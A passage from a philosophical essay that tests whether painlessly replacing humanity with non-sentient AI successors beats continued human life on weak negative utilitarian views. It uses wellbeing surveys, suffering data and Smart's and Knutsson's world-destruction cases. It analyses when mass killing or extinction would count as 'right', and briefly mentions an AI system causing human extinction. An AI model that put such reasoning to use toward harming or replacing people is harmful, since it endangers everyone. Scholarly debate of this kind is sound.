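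Grilo tried to check the 10% figure by modelling the distribution of answers in 142 countries. With a neutral point of 0.949, the model gave 6.37% of people with negative lives, which Grilo regards as broadly similar to MacAskill's guess. But Grilo made the variation within each country about twice as large as it should be, by dividing the width of the 95% confidence interval by 2 × 0.95 instead of 2 × 1.96. The model therefore puts far too many people at the bottom of the ladder. In Gallup's surveys from 2005 to 2011, 1.7% of people were on step 0, the only step below 0.949.

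Even an accurate percentage would not determine the break-even rate, because it doesn't show how bad the bad lives are. Suppose 90 out of 100 people are on average 3 steps above neutral. If the other 10 are 1 step below neutral, the break-even rate is 270/10 = 27. If they are 5 steps below, it is 270/50 = 5.4. A weak negative utilitarian with a rate of 10 would oppose replacement in the first case and favour it in the second, although 90% of lives are good in both.

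### Does suffering predominate?

Contestabile reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same ladder data. He sets the neutral point at 5 and gives each step below it extra weight, based on the surveys by Caviola and colleagues. The weights rise evenly from 1.5 at step 4 to 3 at step 0. Suffering then makes up 58.6% of the total and happiness 41.4%. On average, his weights multiply suffering by about 2.15. This is above the break-even rate of 1.52, so by these figures a painless replacement would be an improvement.

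Contestabile compares steps that are equally far from 5, such as 3 with 7 and 0 with 10, and finds more weighted suffering than happiness in every pair, so the result does not come from a few extreme lives. Without the weights, every pair has more happiness than suffering. The conclusion also depends on the neutral point. If each step kept its weight, the share of suffering would fall to 32% with a neutral point of 4 instead of 5, and to under 5% with a neutral point of 2.

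MacAskill's lower neutral point is therefore the main threat to Contestabile's argument. Contestabile answers that it marks existential neutrality, where a person is indifferent between living and not existing, rather than hedonic neutrality, where her happiness and suffering balance. Many people would rather live with moderate suffering than not exist, so for them existential neutrality is lower on the ladder than hedonic neutrality. Even if people preferred non-existence only below step 1, it would not follow that those on steps 2 to 4 are happy. Contestabile points to research in which people with such scores typically report dissatisfaction, stress or negative emotions.

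This distinction explains why the surveys in the Happier Lives Institute's review disagree so much. David Benatar draws a related one between a life worth continuing and a life worth starting, and thinks the standard for starting a life should be higher. Surveys that ask people when they would rather be dead are about whether a life is worth continuing, but most of the lives that replacement would prevent have not started.

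But it doesn't follow that hedonic neutrality is at 5. Contestabile argues that researchers designed such scales to be symmetrical, and he cites the 5.30 result from the British pilot study. But that study concerned satisfaction, and a person could be dissatisfied with how her life has turned out but enjoy most of her days. The most recent World Happiness Report gives some reason to think this is common. Helliwell and colleagues find that positive emotions are more than twice as frequent as negative ones, although the average person stands only a little above step 5. If feelings were evenly balanced at step 5, one would expect the two frequencies to be closer. Contestabile objects that such measures count how often people have ups and downs but not how strong they are, so a few terrible hours could outweigh many pleasant ones.

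He also argues that if mild discontent does not count as suffering, mild contentment should not count as happiness, and his result holds if both are left out. This is a fair reply to people who narrow the definition of suffering. But MacAskill can say that he is moving the zero point instead, and that steps 3 and 4 fall on the happy side of it.

Contestabile doesn't conclude that humanity should cease to exist. He mentions two strong objections: most people prefer a life of moderate suffering to non-existence, and happiness may predominate in the future even if it doesn't now.

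### Weighing suffering twice

The break-even test uses amounts of happiness and suffering, so it depends on where the hedonic neutral point is. A person's wish to go on living is relevant to the test only if it reflects how happy she is or expects to be. But the surveys that put the neutral point near 2 mostly ask when life is worth living or better than death, and respondents may already give suffering extra weight when they answer.

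Suppose a weak negative utilitarian gives each unit of suffering the same weight as 3 units of happiness, and the world contains only two people, Karim and Lena. Karim has 50 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and Lena has 20 of happiness and 10 of suffering. The utilitarian values Karim's life at 50 − 30 = 20 and Lena's at 20 − 30 = −10. She therefore considers Lena's life bad on balance, even though Lena has twice as much happiness as suffering. Together the two lives are worth 10, so the utilitarian opposes painlessly replacing both people with non-sentient AI.

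Suppose a researcher learns from a survey that a woman considers Karim's life 20 units above neutral and Lena's 10 units below. The researcher knows that the woman's exchange rate is 3 and multiplies Lena's shortfall by it. This lowers the total from 10 to 20 − 30 = −10, so replacement looks like an improvement, although neither the world nor the woman's values have changed.

A fear of death can cause the opposite error. Someone whose suffering exceeds her happiness may still want to live, and if she names a low neutral point, the researcher will count her as happy. Survey answers probably contain both errors, so it is hard to know in which direction to correct them. Anyone who uses a neutral point of 2 with an exchange rate above 1 should at least have some reason to believe that people on step 2 have about as much happiness as suffering.

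Contestabile avoids the question about existence, but he may weigh suffering twice in another way. He interprets the results of Caviola's team as showing mainly how people experience suffering, rather than a moral judgement that suffering deserves more weight. If suffering feels worse than happiness feels good, a person who chooses step 3 has presumably already taken this into account. Contestabile then multiplies the distance from step 3 to the neutral point by 1.875, which would count the difference again. His weights make more sense if they express a moral priority.

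### Can the answers bear this much weight?

Adding up ladder answers requires that the same number mean roughly the same thing to different people, and it may not. When Samuelsson and colleagues asked what a satisfaction score of 10 meant, 34% of participants chose the most satisfied any human could be, and 42% the most satisfied they personally could become. These two levels may be very different for someone in poor health or deep poverty. Only 70% of participants interpreted the bottom of the scale in the same way as they interpreted the top.

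The problem is worse between countries. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares ladder and satisfaction answers from three global surveys. African respondents reported satisfaction 1.8 points higher on average in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's survey, although the question was the same. That is about the difference between a neutral point of 1, which gives a break-even rate of 256, and one of 2.82, which gives a rate of 20. In another survey, one in seven respondents in Egypt chose 5 on the ladder and 10 for satisfaction. Among respondents in Tanzania who chose step 0 of the ladder, the most common satisfaction answer was 0, but nearly half as many chose 10. Some of these people may have misunderstood one of the questions or answered almost at random.

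A few confused answers can matter a great deal if the neutral point is low. At a neutral point of 1, all the suffering in the calculation comes from the 1.7% of people on step 0. If half of them belonged on step 5, the break-even rate would roughly double, from 256 to more than 500. At a neutral point of 5, it would rise only from 1.5 to 1.6. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* finds that the ladder and the satisfaction question generally show similar links with income, unemployment and marriage. This supports conclusions about what makes people better or worse off, but calculating the break-even rate also requires knowing how far people are from the neutral point.

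The calculation also assumes that all steps on the satisfaction scale are the same size. Of the 128 people in the British pilot study, 72 thought they used the scale this way, 20 thought the gaps were larger near the ends, and the rest chose other patterns. The researchers also tested the assumption with measurable quantities. Participants' average heights for 0, 5 and 10 on a scale of tallness were 138, 169 and 197 centimetres, which are almost evenly spaced. For income, the corresponding figures were about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000, so the upper half of the scale covered about seven times as much money as the lower half.

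Nobody knows whether each step on the scale represents the same change in wellbeing. If each step below the neutral point were twice as large as a step above it, S would double and every break-even rate in the table would halve. The rate at 2.82, for example, would be 10 instead of 20. If the steps above neutral were larger, the rates would rise.

Gallup's survey leaves out children under 15, and Contestabile argues that it underrepresents people who are extremely poor, homeless, seriously ill or displaced by war. He estimates that these groups contain 2.5 to 2.6 billion people before allowing for overlap, which he thinks is substantial. He doesn't include them in his 58.6% because many of them do take part in surveys and nobody knows how the others would answer. But counting the people Gallup misses could have a large effect. If there were five of them on step 1 for every hundred people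 in the data, then at a neutral point of 2.82, suffering would rise from 13.2 to 22.3 units and the break-even rate would fall from 20 to about 12.

Benatar objects more generally to relying on people's reports about their lives. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that people consistently overestimate how well their lives are going because they remember good experiences more easily than bad ones, get used to misfortune, and compare themselves with other people, whose lives have many of the same defects. If he is right, most people could sincerely but wrongly say that their lives are good.

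If everyone placed themselves one step too high on the ladder, correcting their answers would have the same effect as raising the neutral point from 2.82 to 3.82, and the break-even rate would fall from 20 to about 6. If everyone were two steps too high, the rate would fall to about 1.9, and many people with ordinary exchange rates would have to favour a painless replacement.

Contestabile defends self-reports, though he has no interest in making life look better than it is. He cites research showing that they are consistent over time and agree with other measures of wellbeing. This is a good reply to the suspicion that the answers are meaningless, but a weaker reply to Benatar, because if everyone rated their life one step too high, the answers would still be consistent and happier people would still give higher numbers than unhappier ones.

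Benatar's point about misfortune is less convincing on a view that counts only happiness and suffering. If someone gets used to a disability and feels better, her suffering has decreased, and she is right to report a better life. His point about memory is harder to dismiss, because a person who forgets her worst hours will leave them out when she chooses a step on the ladder. But there are limits to how far people overrate their lives. Nearly a third of the people in Gallup's surveys from 2005 to 2011 placed themselves below the middle of the ladder, and the average of 1.4 in Afghanistan shows that people in terrible circumstances can still rate their lives as bad.

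## Moment-to-moment experience and extreme suffering

Researchers can avoid some distortions of memory by asking people during the day how they feel at that moment, instead of asking how their life is going. A weak negative utilitarian who gives extra weight to each episode of suffering needs these reports anyway, because a single rating of a whole life doesn't show how many bad hours it contains or how bad they are.

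Experience sampling asks people about their current experience several times a day, on a phone or handheld computer, but it is expensive and burdensome. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) describes a cheaper alternative, the day reconstruction method. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the drive to work, and rate twelve feelings in each episode from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

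When researchers tried this with 909 working women in Texas, the women reported being least tired around noon. Experience sampling shows the same pattern. Women who were guessing might have said that tiredness builds up all day, so these women were probably remembering their day. They felt at least somewhat happy 95% of the time, and angry or hostile 23% of the time.

### How much of the day is unpleasant

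To summarise such data, Krueger and colleagues propose the U-index, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. If a woman rates her drive to work 3 for happy, 2 for friendly and 4 for frustrated, the whole drive counts as unpleasant. If 2 of her 16 waking hours are like this, her U-index is 12.5%. Someone who gives higher or lower numbers to the same feelings gets the same result, as long as she rates good and bad feelings in the same way. According to Margin Notes, a website that summarises Kahneman's work, Americans spend about 20% of their waking time in an unpleasant state.

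If pleasant and unpleasant hours are equally intense, a U-index of 20% gives a break-even rate of 80/20 = 4 for a painless transition. More generally, let U be the share of unpleasant time, a the average intensity of pleasant hours and b the average intensity of unpleasant ones. Then

w* = (1 − U)a / (Ub).

If unpleasant hours are on average twice as intense as pleasant ones, the rate falls from 4 to 2. Krueger and colleagues deliberately leave out a and b because they trust people's rankings of their own feelings more than the numbers people give them. They admit that this loses information, just as a poverty rate doesn't show how poor the poor are. The U-index also treats an hour with happiness rated 4 and worry rated 3 as entirely pleasant, though someone who gives weight to every episode of suffering would want to count the worry.

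Larger surveys have similar problems. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* cite research by Ed Diener and colleagues in which 74% of respondents reported more positive than negative feelings the day before, and 18% reported the reverse. MacAskill doubts that this shows a positive balance. The positive questions asked whether people had smiled or laughed and whether they had felt much enjoyment, while the negative ones asked about worry, sadness, depression and anger. It takes much less happiness to laugh once than misery to report feeling depressed.

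American figures may also be too favourable to represent the world as a whole. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used 1.7 million experience-sampling reports from 33,391 employed American adults and found that people with higher incomes felt better from moment to moment, across the whole income range. If this relationship also holds between countries, employed Americans will have fewer bad hours than the average person worldwide.

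Loewenstein (2009), in *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile*, objects that the U-index misses much of what people value. During the Second World War, his father was so hungry in a prisoner-of-war camp that he dug up worms to eat, yet he later called his time there the peak experience of his life. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, in *Rejoinder*, reply that they did not intend to measure every aspect of wellbeing. A utilitarian who counts only happiness and suffering can also accept that his time in the camp was mostly bad. Such a utilitarian has more reason to worry about Loewenstein's objection that the index ignores the dramatic highs and lows of experience.

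### The hours people would skip

Another way to look for bad hours is to ask people which ones they would rather skip. Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene prompted 8,500 people at random times and asked whether they would jump to the end of what they were doing if this had no negative consequences. The activity would still get done, so someone who skipped making tea would next find herself drinking it. On average, people would skip about 40% of their waking time. The study was unpublished when MacAskill described it in *What We Owe the Future*, and Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip* quotes his description.

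The blog post *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) assumes that people skip an experience only if it is worse than nothing. It calculates that the average American would skip 23 of 57 adult years.

But wanting to skip an hour doesn't show that the hour contains suffering. A person who feels nothing in particular while waiting for a train loses no happiness by skipping the wait. She may even skip something mildly pleasant because she is impatient for what comes next. MacAskill gives the example of an enjoyable car journey to a theme park. He calls the impulse to skip it irrational, because the theme park will still be there at the end and skipping only removes some enjoyment, but people asked whether they would skip an experience could easily answer on that impulse.

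MacAskill doubts that impatience explains the results. In a smaller study using day reconstruction, people skipped a similar share of the previous day, even though it was over and they had nothing left to be impatient for. Happier people also skipped less. If people only skipped the hours that were worse than the rest of their own day, happy and unhappy people should have skipped about the same amount.

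These are good reasons to think that people respond to how good an hour is in itself, but they don't show that people start skipping exactly at zero. Suppose everyone skips any hour worth less than 1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Happier people would skip less because they have fewer such hours, but many of the skipped hours could still be slightly pleasant. People may also choose to keep unpleasant hours. Someone sitting with a dying parent may be miserable and still not want to miss it.

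The break-even rate depends on this difference. If all the skipped hours were bad, and as intense as the others were good, the rate would be 60/40 = 1.5. If half of them were dull and worth zero, it would be 60/20 = 3. These figures match the range of exchange rates that Caviola and colleagues found when people judged whole worlds, so many ordinary weak negative utilitarians would favour a painless replacement on the first interpretation and oppose it on the second.

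MacAskill also reports that participants' bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and that the bad outweighed the good for more than a tenth of people. The 60% figure implies a break-even rate of about 1.7. But if participants decided for themselves how much good each bad experience cancelled, they may have already given suffering extra weight, and comparing this rate with an exchange rate would then count that weight twice. The samples were wealthier and better educated than the population, and the results do not represent the lives of prisoners or homeless people.

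### How intense experiences can get

The calculations so far have assumed that bad hours are about as intense as good ones, or perhaps twice as intense. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) proposes a much wider range, in which the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest and happen often enough to matter for policy. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and a heavy-tailed distribution is one in which extreme values are less rare than in a bell curve. The rival "constrained valence" hypothesis holds that the strongest experiences are at most 10 times as intense as the mildest, or that anything stronger is too rare to matter.

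In a pilot survey, the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 97 responses after removing likely bots. Participants described their most painful and most pleasurable experiences and said how many times as intense each was as the second most intense. The median answer was 2 for both pain and pleasure. If intensity kept halving with each step down the ranking, the top experience would be 128 times as intense as the eighth.

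That is a large extrapolation, because participants compared only experiences at the top of the range. The researchers also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, drawn from either a bell curve or a heavier-tailed lognormal distribution, and the lognormal simulations fit the answers better. But the researchers first rescaled the real and simulated ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the better fit is evidence about the pattern of the ratios and only weak evidence about their size. People may also exaggerate the worst pain of their lives or have trouble putting a number on it.

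The survey does raise doubts about ordinary 0-to-10 scales, which participants also used to rate their experiences. For pain, 86% described a larger ratio between two experiences than their ratings implied. For example, someone might rate two pains 10 and 8 but call the worse one twice as intense. The researchers suggest that people may use the scale fairly evenly up to about 8 or 9, then fit a wide range of experiences into the remaining points. They recommend checking whether conclusions would change if the step from 8 to 10 were as large as the step from 0 to 8.

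The hypothesis covers pleasure as well as pain, so extreme intensity doesn't automatically favour replacement. Its supporters conclude that the future could be "almost unimaginably better" than the present. The effect on the break-even rate depends on how much time people spend at each extreme.

### How common extreme suffering is

Neither experience sampling nor day reconstruction is well suited to finding extreme suffering. Such suffering is rare, so researchers would have to follow people for a long time, and someone in agony is unlikely to stop and answer a questionnaire.

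Between September 2024 and March 2025, 485 people completed an online pilot survey by OPIS, an organisation that works to prevent intense suffering. They rated their current suffering and chose up to three conditions that had caused some of the worst suffering of their lives. They also looked back over a year and estimated how long they had spent at different levels of suffering. OPIS classed suffering rated 9 or 10 out of 10 as extreme.

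People with cluster headaches, which cause excruciating attacks of pain around one eye, reported an average of 112 days of extreme suffering a year. The average was 119 days for tinnitus and 90 for loneliness, but these groups had only 13 and 9 people.

OPIS itself thinks respondents greatly overestimated these durations, probably by counting whole days or weeks when the worst moments were much shorter. It calculates that three hours of severe attacks a day, for three months a year in most patients and all year in the rest, would total about 17 days per patient. An earlier estimate, which also allowed for milder attacks and treatment, was about one day. OPIS recruited some respondents through patient groups, and respondents chose the conditions that had hurt them most, so the averages don't describe typical cases.

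But ratings of current experience probably miss some extreme suffering. Only one of the 485 respondents rated their physical pain at that moment as 10, and that person did not have cluster headaches. People with cluster headaches often rate their attacks as 10, but they are unlikely to fill in a form during an attack.

The survey also suggests that a life-satisfaction score can hide extreme suffering. The 42 people who currently had cluster headaches and named them as their first condition gave their lives an average score of 5.5 out of 10, which is above all but one of the neutral points in Dupret and Plant's review. Someone who weights whole lives might therefore count these people as having good lives and give their attacks no extra weight.

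### One hour in a thousand

Even a small amount of extreme suffering can lower the break-even rate. Suppose that 1,000 hours of human life contain 800 happy hours and 200 hours of mild suffering, all at intensity 1. The break-even rate is 800/200 = 4. If one of the 200 bad hours instead contains extreme suffering at intensity 100, total suffering rises to 199 + 100 = 299 units and the rate falls to about 2.7. Also replacing one happy hour with an hour of bliss at intensity 100 would raise the rate only to about 3.

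Now suppose that a weak negative utilitarian, like Anna in Althaus's example, uses separate weights: 1.5 for mild suffering and v for extreme suffering. The 1,000 hours are then worth

800 − 1.5 × 199 − 100v = 501.5 − 100v.

This is negative if v exceeds about 5. She would then favour a painless replacement, even though four-fifths of human life is happy and she gives most suffering only a modest extra weight. The result depends heavily on how common extreme suffering is.

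| Share of time in extreme suffering | Break-even rate (w*) with one weight for all suffering | Extreme weight (v) above which replacement is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | None |
| 0.001% | 3.98 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 3.8 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The OPIS survey is not enough to tell which row is realistic. About 1 person in 2,000 has cluster headaches in a given year. If each of them spent 17 days a year in extreme suffering, that would make up about 0.002% of all human time, and 112 days would make up about 0.015%. About 2% of people have severe tinnitus. If each of them spent 119 days a year in extreme suffering, that would make up 0.65%, but the 119-day average comes from 13 people who were almost certainly worse off than most people with severe tinnitus.

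The intensity of 100 is also uncertain. Only the product of intensity and weight matters, so someone who thinks agony is 10 times as intense as mild suffering would reach the same conclusion by giving it a weight of 50 instead of 5.

The weight given to suffering can also rise smoothly with intensity. Let suffering of intensity i have the weight 1.5 × iᵏ, which rises more steeply when k is larger. The last column of the table shows how much extreme suffering the human future could contain before a painless replacement became better.

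| k | Weight at intensity 100 | Happy hours needed to outweigh one extreme hour | Highest tolerable share of extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.34% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1,500 | 0.033% |
| 1 | 150 | 15,000 | 0.0033% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 1.5 million | 0.000033% |

With k = 2, cluster headaches alone would make replacement better if the attacks have an intensity of 100, even at one day per patient per year. A lexical-threshold view implies the same if such attacks pass its threshold. But on the steep weak view, about 1.5 million hours of happiness, or three waking lifetimes, would outweigh one extreme hour, whereas on the lexical-threshold view no amount would. If medicine made extreme suffering a thousand times rarer, the weak negative utilitarian might come to favour humanity's continuation, but someone with the lexical-threshold view would not while any such hour remained.

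It is hard to know how steep the weights should be. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* points out that a person sitting at her computer might accept a day of torture in exchange for ten extra happy years, but judge differently while being tortured. Most people who choose a weight for agony have never experienced it, and may not realise how bad it is. But a person in agony may be unable to think about anything except making it stop, so she may give too little weight to the ten years.

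## The suffering of the transition and the wrong of killing

The transition itself could cause agony, for example if humanity ended through war or famine. In the break-even test, T is only the extra suffering that replacement causes, because everyone alive today will die anyway, most of them after an illness, and most will leave people who mourn them.

Suppose a man's natural death would cause 3 units of suffering, counting his last illness and his family's grief, and the transition would kill him in a way that causes 4. We can set T at 1, the extra suffering, and leave the other 3 units out of S, the suffering that continued human life would contain. We can also set T at 4 and include the 3 units in S, since S − T is the same either way. But subtracting the 3 units from T and also including them in S would count them twice, which would make replacement look better than it is.

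T can even be negative. If everyone died painlessly at the same moment, nobody would remain to grieve, and the 3 units of suffering from the man's natural death would never occur.

The suffering that comes from being the last generation may also have to be subtracted. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that humanity cannot last forever, because the universe will eventually become too cold for life. Some generation has to be the last, so postponing the end passes that misfortune on to other people instead of preventing it. If a last generation in the distant future would suffer as much as one living now, the two amounts cancel out. But a later last generation might suffer less, because it could be much smaller or could die too suddenly to know that it was the last.

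### Sudden, violent and gradual endings

The size of T depends on how replacement happens. Handfield notes that people have reason to spare each other famine and war whether or not the species should continue. Similarly, the pain of a transition is a reason to look for a gentler one, and it counts against replacement itself only if no gentler one is available.

A sudden, painless end that nobody expected would cause no extra suffering. A violent end would add fear and injury, and grief if some people outlived others. A catastrophe lasting one month would have to add 60 times the usual monthly suffering to equal what people would otherwise suffer in five years.

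If humanity instead ended gradually through falling births, nobody would have to die early, but the process would take decades. Benatar calls this "phased extinction" in *Better Never to Have Been*. He thinks there should be no more people, but expects the last ones to suffer a great deal unless the end is sudden. If births fall too fast, there are not enough young adults to support the old. People in a very small population also lose things that depend on numbers, such as company. In Benatar's extreme example, Adam and Eve have no children, and Eve is alone once Adam dies.

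Benatar compares stopping all births immediately with letting them continue at about 75% of the replacement rate. In a slow decline, fewer people suffer the hardship of being last, but new people are created, each of whom he thinks is harmed by existing. A weak negative utilitarian who favours replacement faces a similar choice. Suppose an ordinary life contains 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and she thinks it takes 30 units of happiness to offset 1 of suffering. She values such a life at 20 − 30 = −10.

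If each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, the sixteenth new generation is about 1% as large as the original one. Being last then affects 99% fewer people, but the decline has added nearly three new lives for every person in the original generation. The utilitarian values three new lives at −30, and she values preventing 1 unit of suffering at 30. If the generations in between live ordinary lives, she should therefore prefer the slow decline only if being last would add more than about 1 unit of suffering to a life, doubling the usual amount. Giving more weight to suffering makes her want births to stop sooner. With an exchange rate of 100, she would value each new life at −80 and prefer the slow decline only if being last would add more than 2.4 units.

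Machines could prevent some of the hardship Benatar describes. If non-sentient successors can run farms and hospitals, old people no longer depend on a shrinking number of young people. Loneliness may be harder to prevent, because some people would not enjoy the company of a machine that feels nothing.

Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that Benatar treats the final population as a single block, although people differ enormously in their access to the essentials of life. The poorest might therefore bear most of the hardship. If the total suffering were the same, someone who gives every unit equal weight would consider starvation for a few no worse than mild inconvenience for everyone, but someone like Anna, whose exchange rate is higher for severe suffering, would consider it worse.

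### Knowing that nobody will come after

People might also suffer from knowing they are the last. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, takes an example from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live a normal lifespan, so nobody has to lose a loved one early, but Scheffler expects such a world to be full of apathy and despair. Cancer researchers would have less reason to look for a cure that might come too late to help anyone, and people who work to keep a tradition alive would know they were going to fail. He finds it plausible that even food, music and sex would give less pleasure, as they do in the novel.

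Scheffler admits this is speculation. He considers the objection that people in the novel despair because they had expected humanity to continue. On this view, people who had always known they were the last generation might be no more troubled by it than people now are by their own mortality. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, but he has no evidence from real people. The novel doesn't clearly support him either. The Philosophers' Magazine's *If There Is No Afterlife, Does Anything Matter?* points out that its protagonist, Theo, is already bored and numb before the infertility begins, and that he recovers because he falls in love.

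Replacement by AI might be easier to accept than Scheffler's scenario. Handfield thinks the achievements of later beings can benefit people alive now, even if those beings belong to another species, as long as there is some cultural continuity. A physicist who regarded the machines as heirs could hope they would finish her work.

A utilitarian who counts only happiness and suffering would care only whether the physicist believes this, because a false belief in worthy heirs would reduce her despair as much as a true one. People who don't know that the end is coming also can't despair about it. Scheffler, by contrast, argues that people care about more than their own experiences, so the loss of humanity's future can matter to them even if it happens after their deaths.

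Apathy also takes away happiness. In the break-even test, the happiness the last generations lose must be added to H, and their extra suffering to T. Both additions raise the break-even rate.

### When the transition decides the verdict

Suppose humanity has 20 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering a year, and a violent transition causes as much extra suffering as people would otherwise have in five years, so T = 5. If humanity would have lasted another ten years, replacement removes 200 units of happiness and prevents a net 10 − 5 = 5 units of suffering, so the break-even rate is 200/5 = 40. If humanity would have lasted another 100 years, the rate is 2,000/95, or about 21.1, and for 1,000 years it is 20,000/995, or about 20.1.

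For a gradual transition, suppose that births stop and the population falls evenly to zero over 80 years instead of staying the same size. As before, the ordinary happiness and suffering of the people already alive cancel out. In a pessimistic version of Scheffler's scenario, they suffer twice as much as usual and have half the usual happiness.

| Transition | Break-even rate if humanity had 10 years left | 100 years left | 1,000 years left |
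|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and painless | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Violent, with T = 5 | 40 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| Gradual, last generations live as usual | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gradual, last generations despair | None | 80 | 21.3 |

"None" means that replacement is worse at every exchange rate. With ten years left, stopping births would prevent about 0.6 units of ordinary suffering, but the despair of the living would add about 9.4. With 100 years left, it would prevent 60 units, and despair would add 40.

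In these figures, the transition that spares everyone an early death can cause the most suffering, because it lasts so long. The difference between a painless and a painful transition becomes small if humanity would otherwise have lasted a long time. If a transition causes k years' worth of suffering and humanity would have lasted n years, the break-even rate is n/(n − k) times the rate for a painless transition. Five years' worth of suffering doubles the rate if humanity had 10 years left, raises it by 10% if it had 55, and by 1% if it had 505.

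Even a large increase may not change anyone's verdict. Someone with an exchange rate of 3 opposes replacement in every case in the table, and someone with a rate of 100 favours it in all but one. With 100 years left, the violent transition changes the verdict only for people whose rates are between 20 and 21.1.

T would matter more if there were less happiness for each unit of suffering. If the ratio of happiness to suffering were 1.5, which is close to the result for a neutral point of 5 on the Cantril ladder, someone with an exchange rate of 3 would favour a painless replacement. She would oppose a painful one only if it caused at least half as much suffering as it prevented.

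The calculation also assumes that all suffering has the same weight. If the transition's suffering were severe enough to count 20 times as much as ordinary suffering, its 5 units would count as 100. If the human future contained no suffering that severe, replacement would be worse at every exchange rate with 100 years left, but with 1,000 years left the break-even rate would still be only about 22.2.

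Transition suffering can therefore decide the verdict if humanity has little time left, or if the transition is very severe or lasts for decades. Otherwise it matters mainly to people whose exchange rates are just above the ratio of happiness to suffering. For everyone else, the long-run forecast of human happiness and suffering matters far more.

R. N. Smart made much the same point in *Negative Utilitarianism* with his 1958 world-destruction objection. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people alive would certainly suffer to some extent before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering even if one ignored later generations. Smart added that killing might be justifiable on this view even if it were somewhat painful, because the toothache and illness a man can expect will usually far outweigh "the brief misery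 of the stiletto in his back", which means that T is usually much smaller than S even for one person.

In his discussion of ordinary murder, Smart mentions the sorrow of the victim's family and the loss of a breadwinner. But if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to suffer from the deaths. He thought that a utilitarian who values happiness could object to the weapon because of the happiness in the lives it would destroy. A weak negative utilitarian can make this objection too, but it is decisive only if her exchange rate is below the break-even rate.

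### Knutsson's five cases

Smart called using the weapon wicked. That is a judgement about an act, whereas the break-even test only shows which outcome is better. Scheffler doubts that people facing the destruction of the earth would even try to add up its good and bad consequences. But consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so they need an answer to cases like Smart's.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that such cases are at least as damaging to classical utilitarianism as to absolute negative utilitarianism. He discusses two cases that philosophers have used against the negative view, Elimination and Paradise with Suffering, and three that raise problems for the classical view. The table also gives the verdicts that the other views imply, assuming that no better act is available.

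| Case | What someone can do | Absolute negative | Classical | Weak negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone | Right | Right only if future happiness would not exceed suffering | Right only if future happiness would not exceed weighted suffering |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly end a paradise that contains a little mild suffering | Right | Wrong | Wrong unless w is enormous |
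| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when the future would contain more suffering than happiness | Right | Right | Right |
| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with sentient beings whose total wellbeing is slightly greater | Right only if suffering does not increase | Right | Right if the weighted total does not fall |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Do the same in a paradise without suffering | Right if the new beings do not suffer | Right | Right if the new beings do not suffer |

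A weak negative utilitarian faces difficulties of both kinds. Because she counts happiness, she can usually reject the destruction of a paradise that contains a little suffering, but she also has to approve of killing everyone in a perfect paradise to make room for slightly happier beings.

A classical utilitarian has an advantage in Elimination, the case closest to replacement by non-sentient successors, because she gives happiness full weight. But Knutsson's other cases show that she can't claim to reject mass killing in general.

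Knutsson considers the classical utilitarian's cases more objectionable because killing to prevent harm seems less bad than killing to create happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal, a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill members of the public, and killing in war to prevent more violence. They only partly support him. The animal's death is good for the animal, and the officer's target is a threat to others, but most of the people killed in Elimination would be neither in agony nor dangerous, and many would want to live. Killing them also wouldn't rescue future sufferers as the officer rescues bystanders, because those future people would never exist.

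The online version of Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2017) has an appendix on whether such reactions are reliable. Some utilitarians think that evolution has given people an emotional reluctance to use physical force, which makes them condemn killings that are in fact right. Knutsson knows of no reason why this reluctance would distort judgements about killing to reduce suffering any more or less than judgements about killing to increase happiness. If he is right, this explanation doesn't favour either theory over the other.

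### Could killing everyone ever be the best option?

Utilitarians can also reply that killing everyone would never be the best option in real life. According to Knutsson, both kinds of utilitarian have strong reasons to cooperate with people who have other values, partly because cooperation makes them more likely to achieve their most important goals.

He also notes that an AI system that caused human extinction might expand beyond Earth and create vast numbers of sentient beings. For someone who wants to minimise suffering, this is a strong reason not to attempt extinction this way. This reason doesn't apply to successors that are non-sentient by definition, provided they never create anything sentient.

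The chance of failure is another practical reason. Suppose an attempt causes T units of suffering whether or not it succeeds, and succeeds with probability p. The expected gain is proportional to p but T is fixed, so the break-even rate becomes H/(S − T/p). With H = 2,000, S = 100 and T = 5, the rate is 21.1 if success is certain and 40 if the chance of success is one in ten. The true rate could be much higher, because a failed attempt might leave billions of survivors in a ruined world.

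But practical reasons depend on the circumstances. A ruler who was certain of success and needed no one's cooperation would have less reason to refrain. Knutsson thinks it is far from obvious that such a situation will never arise for either kind of utilitarian.

Another reply appeals to indirect utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome, but that people will do more good by developing firm dispositions, such as a refusal to kill, than by calculating in each case. Knutsson objects that killing everyone could still be the right act, even if a person with the best dispositions would never do it. He adds that if calculation is ever appropriate, a choice with such high stakes is a strong candidate for it.

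### Rights, consent and a better outcome

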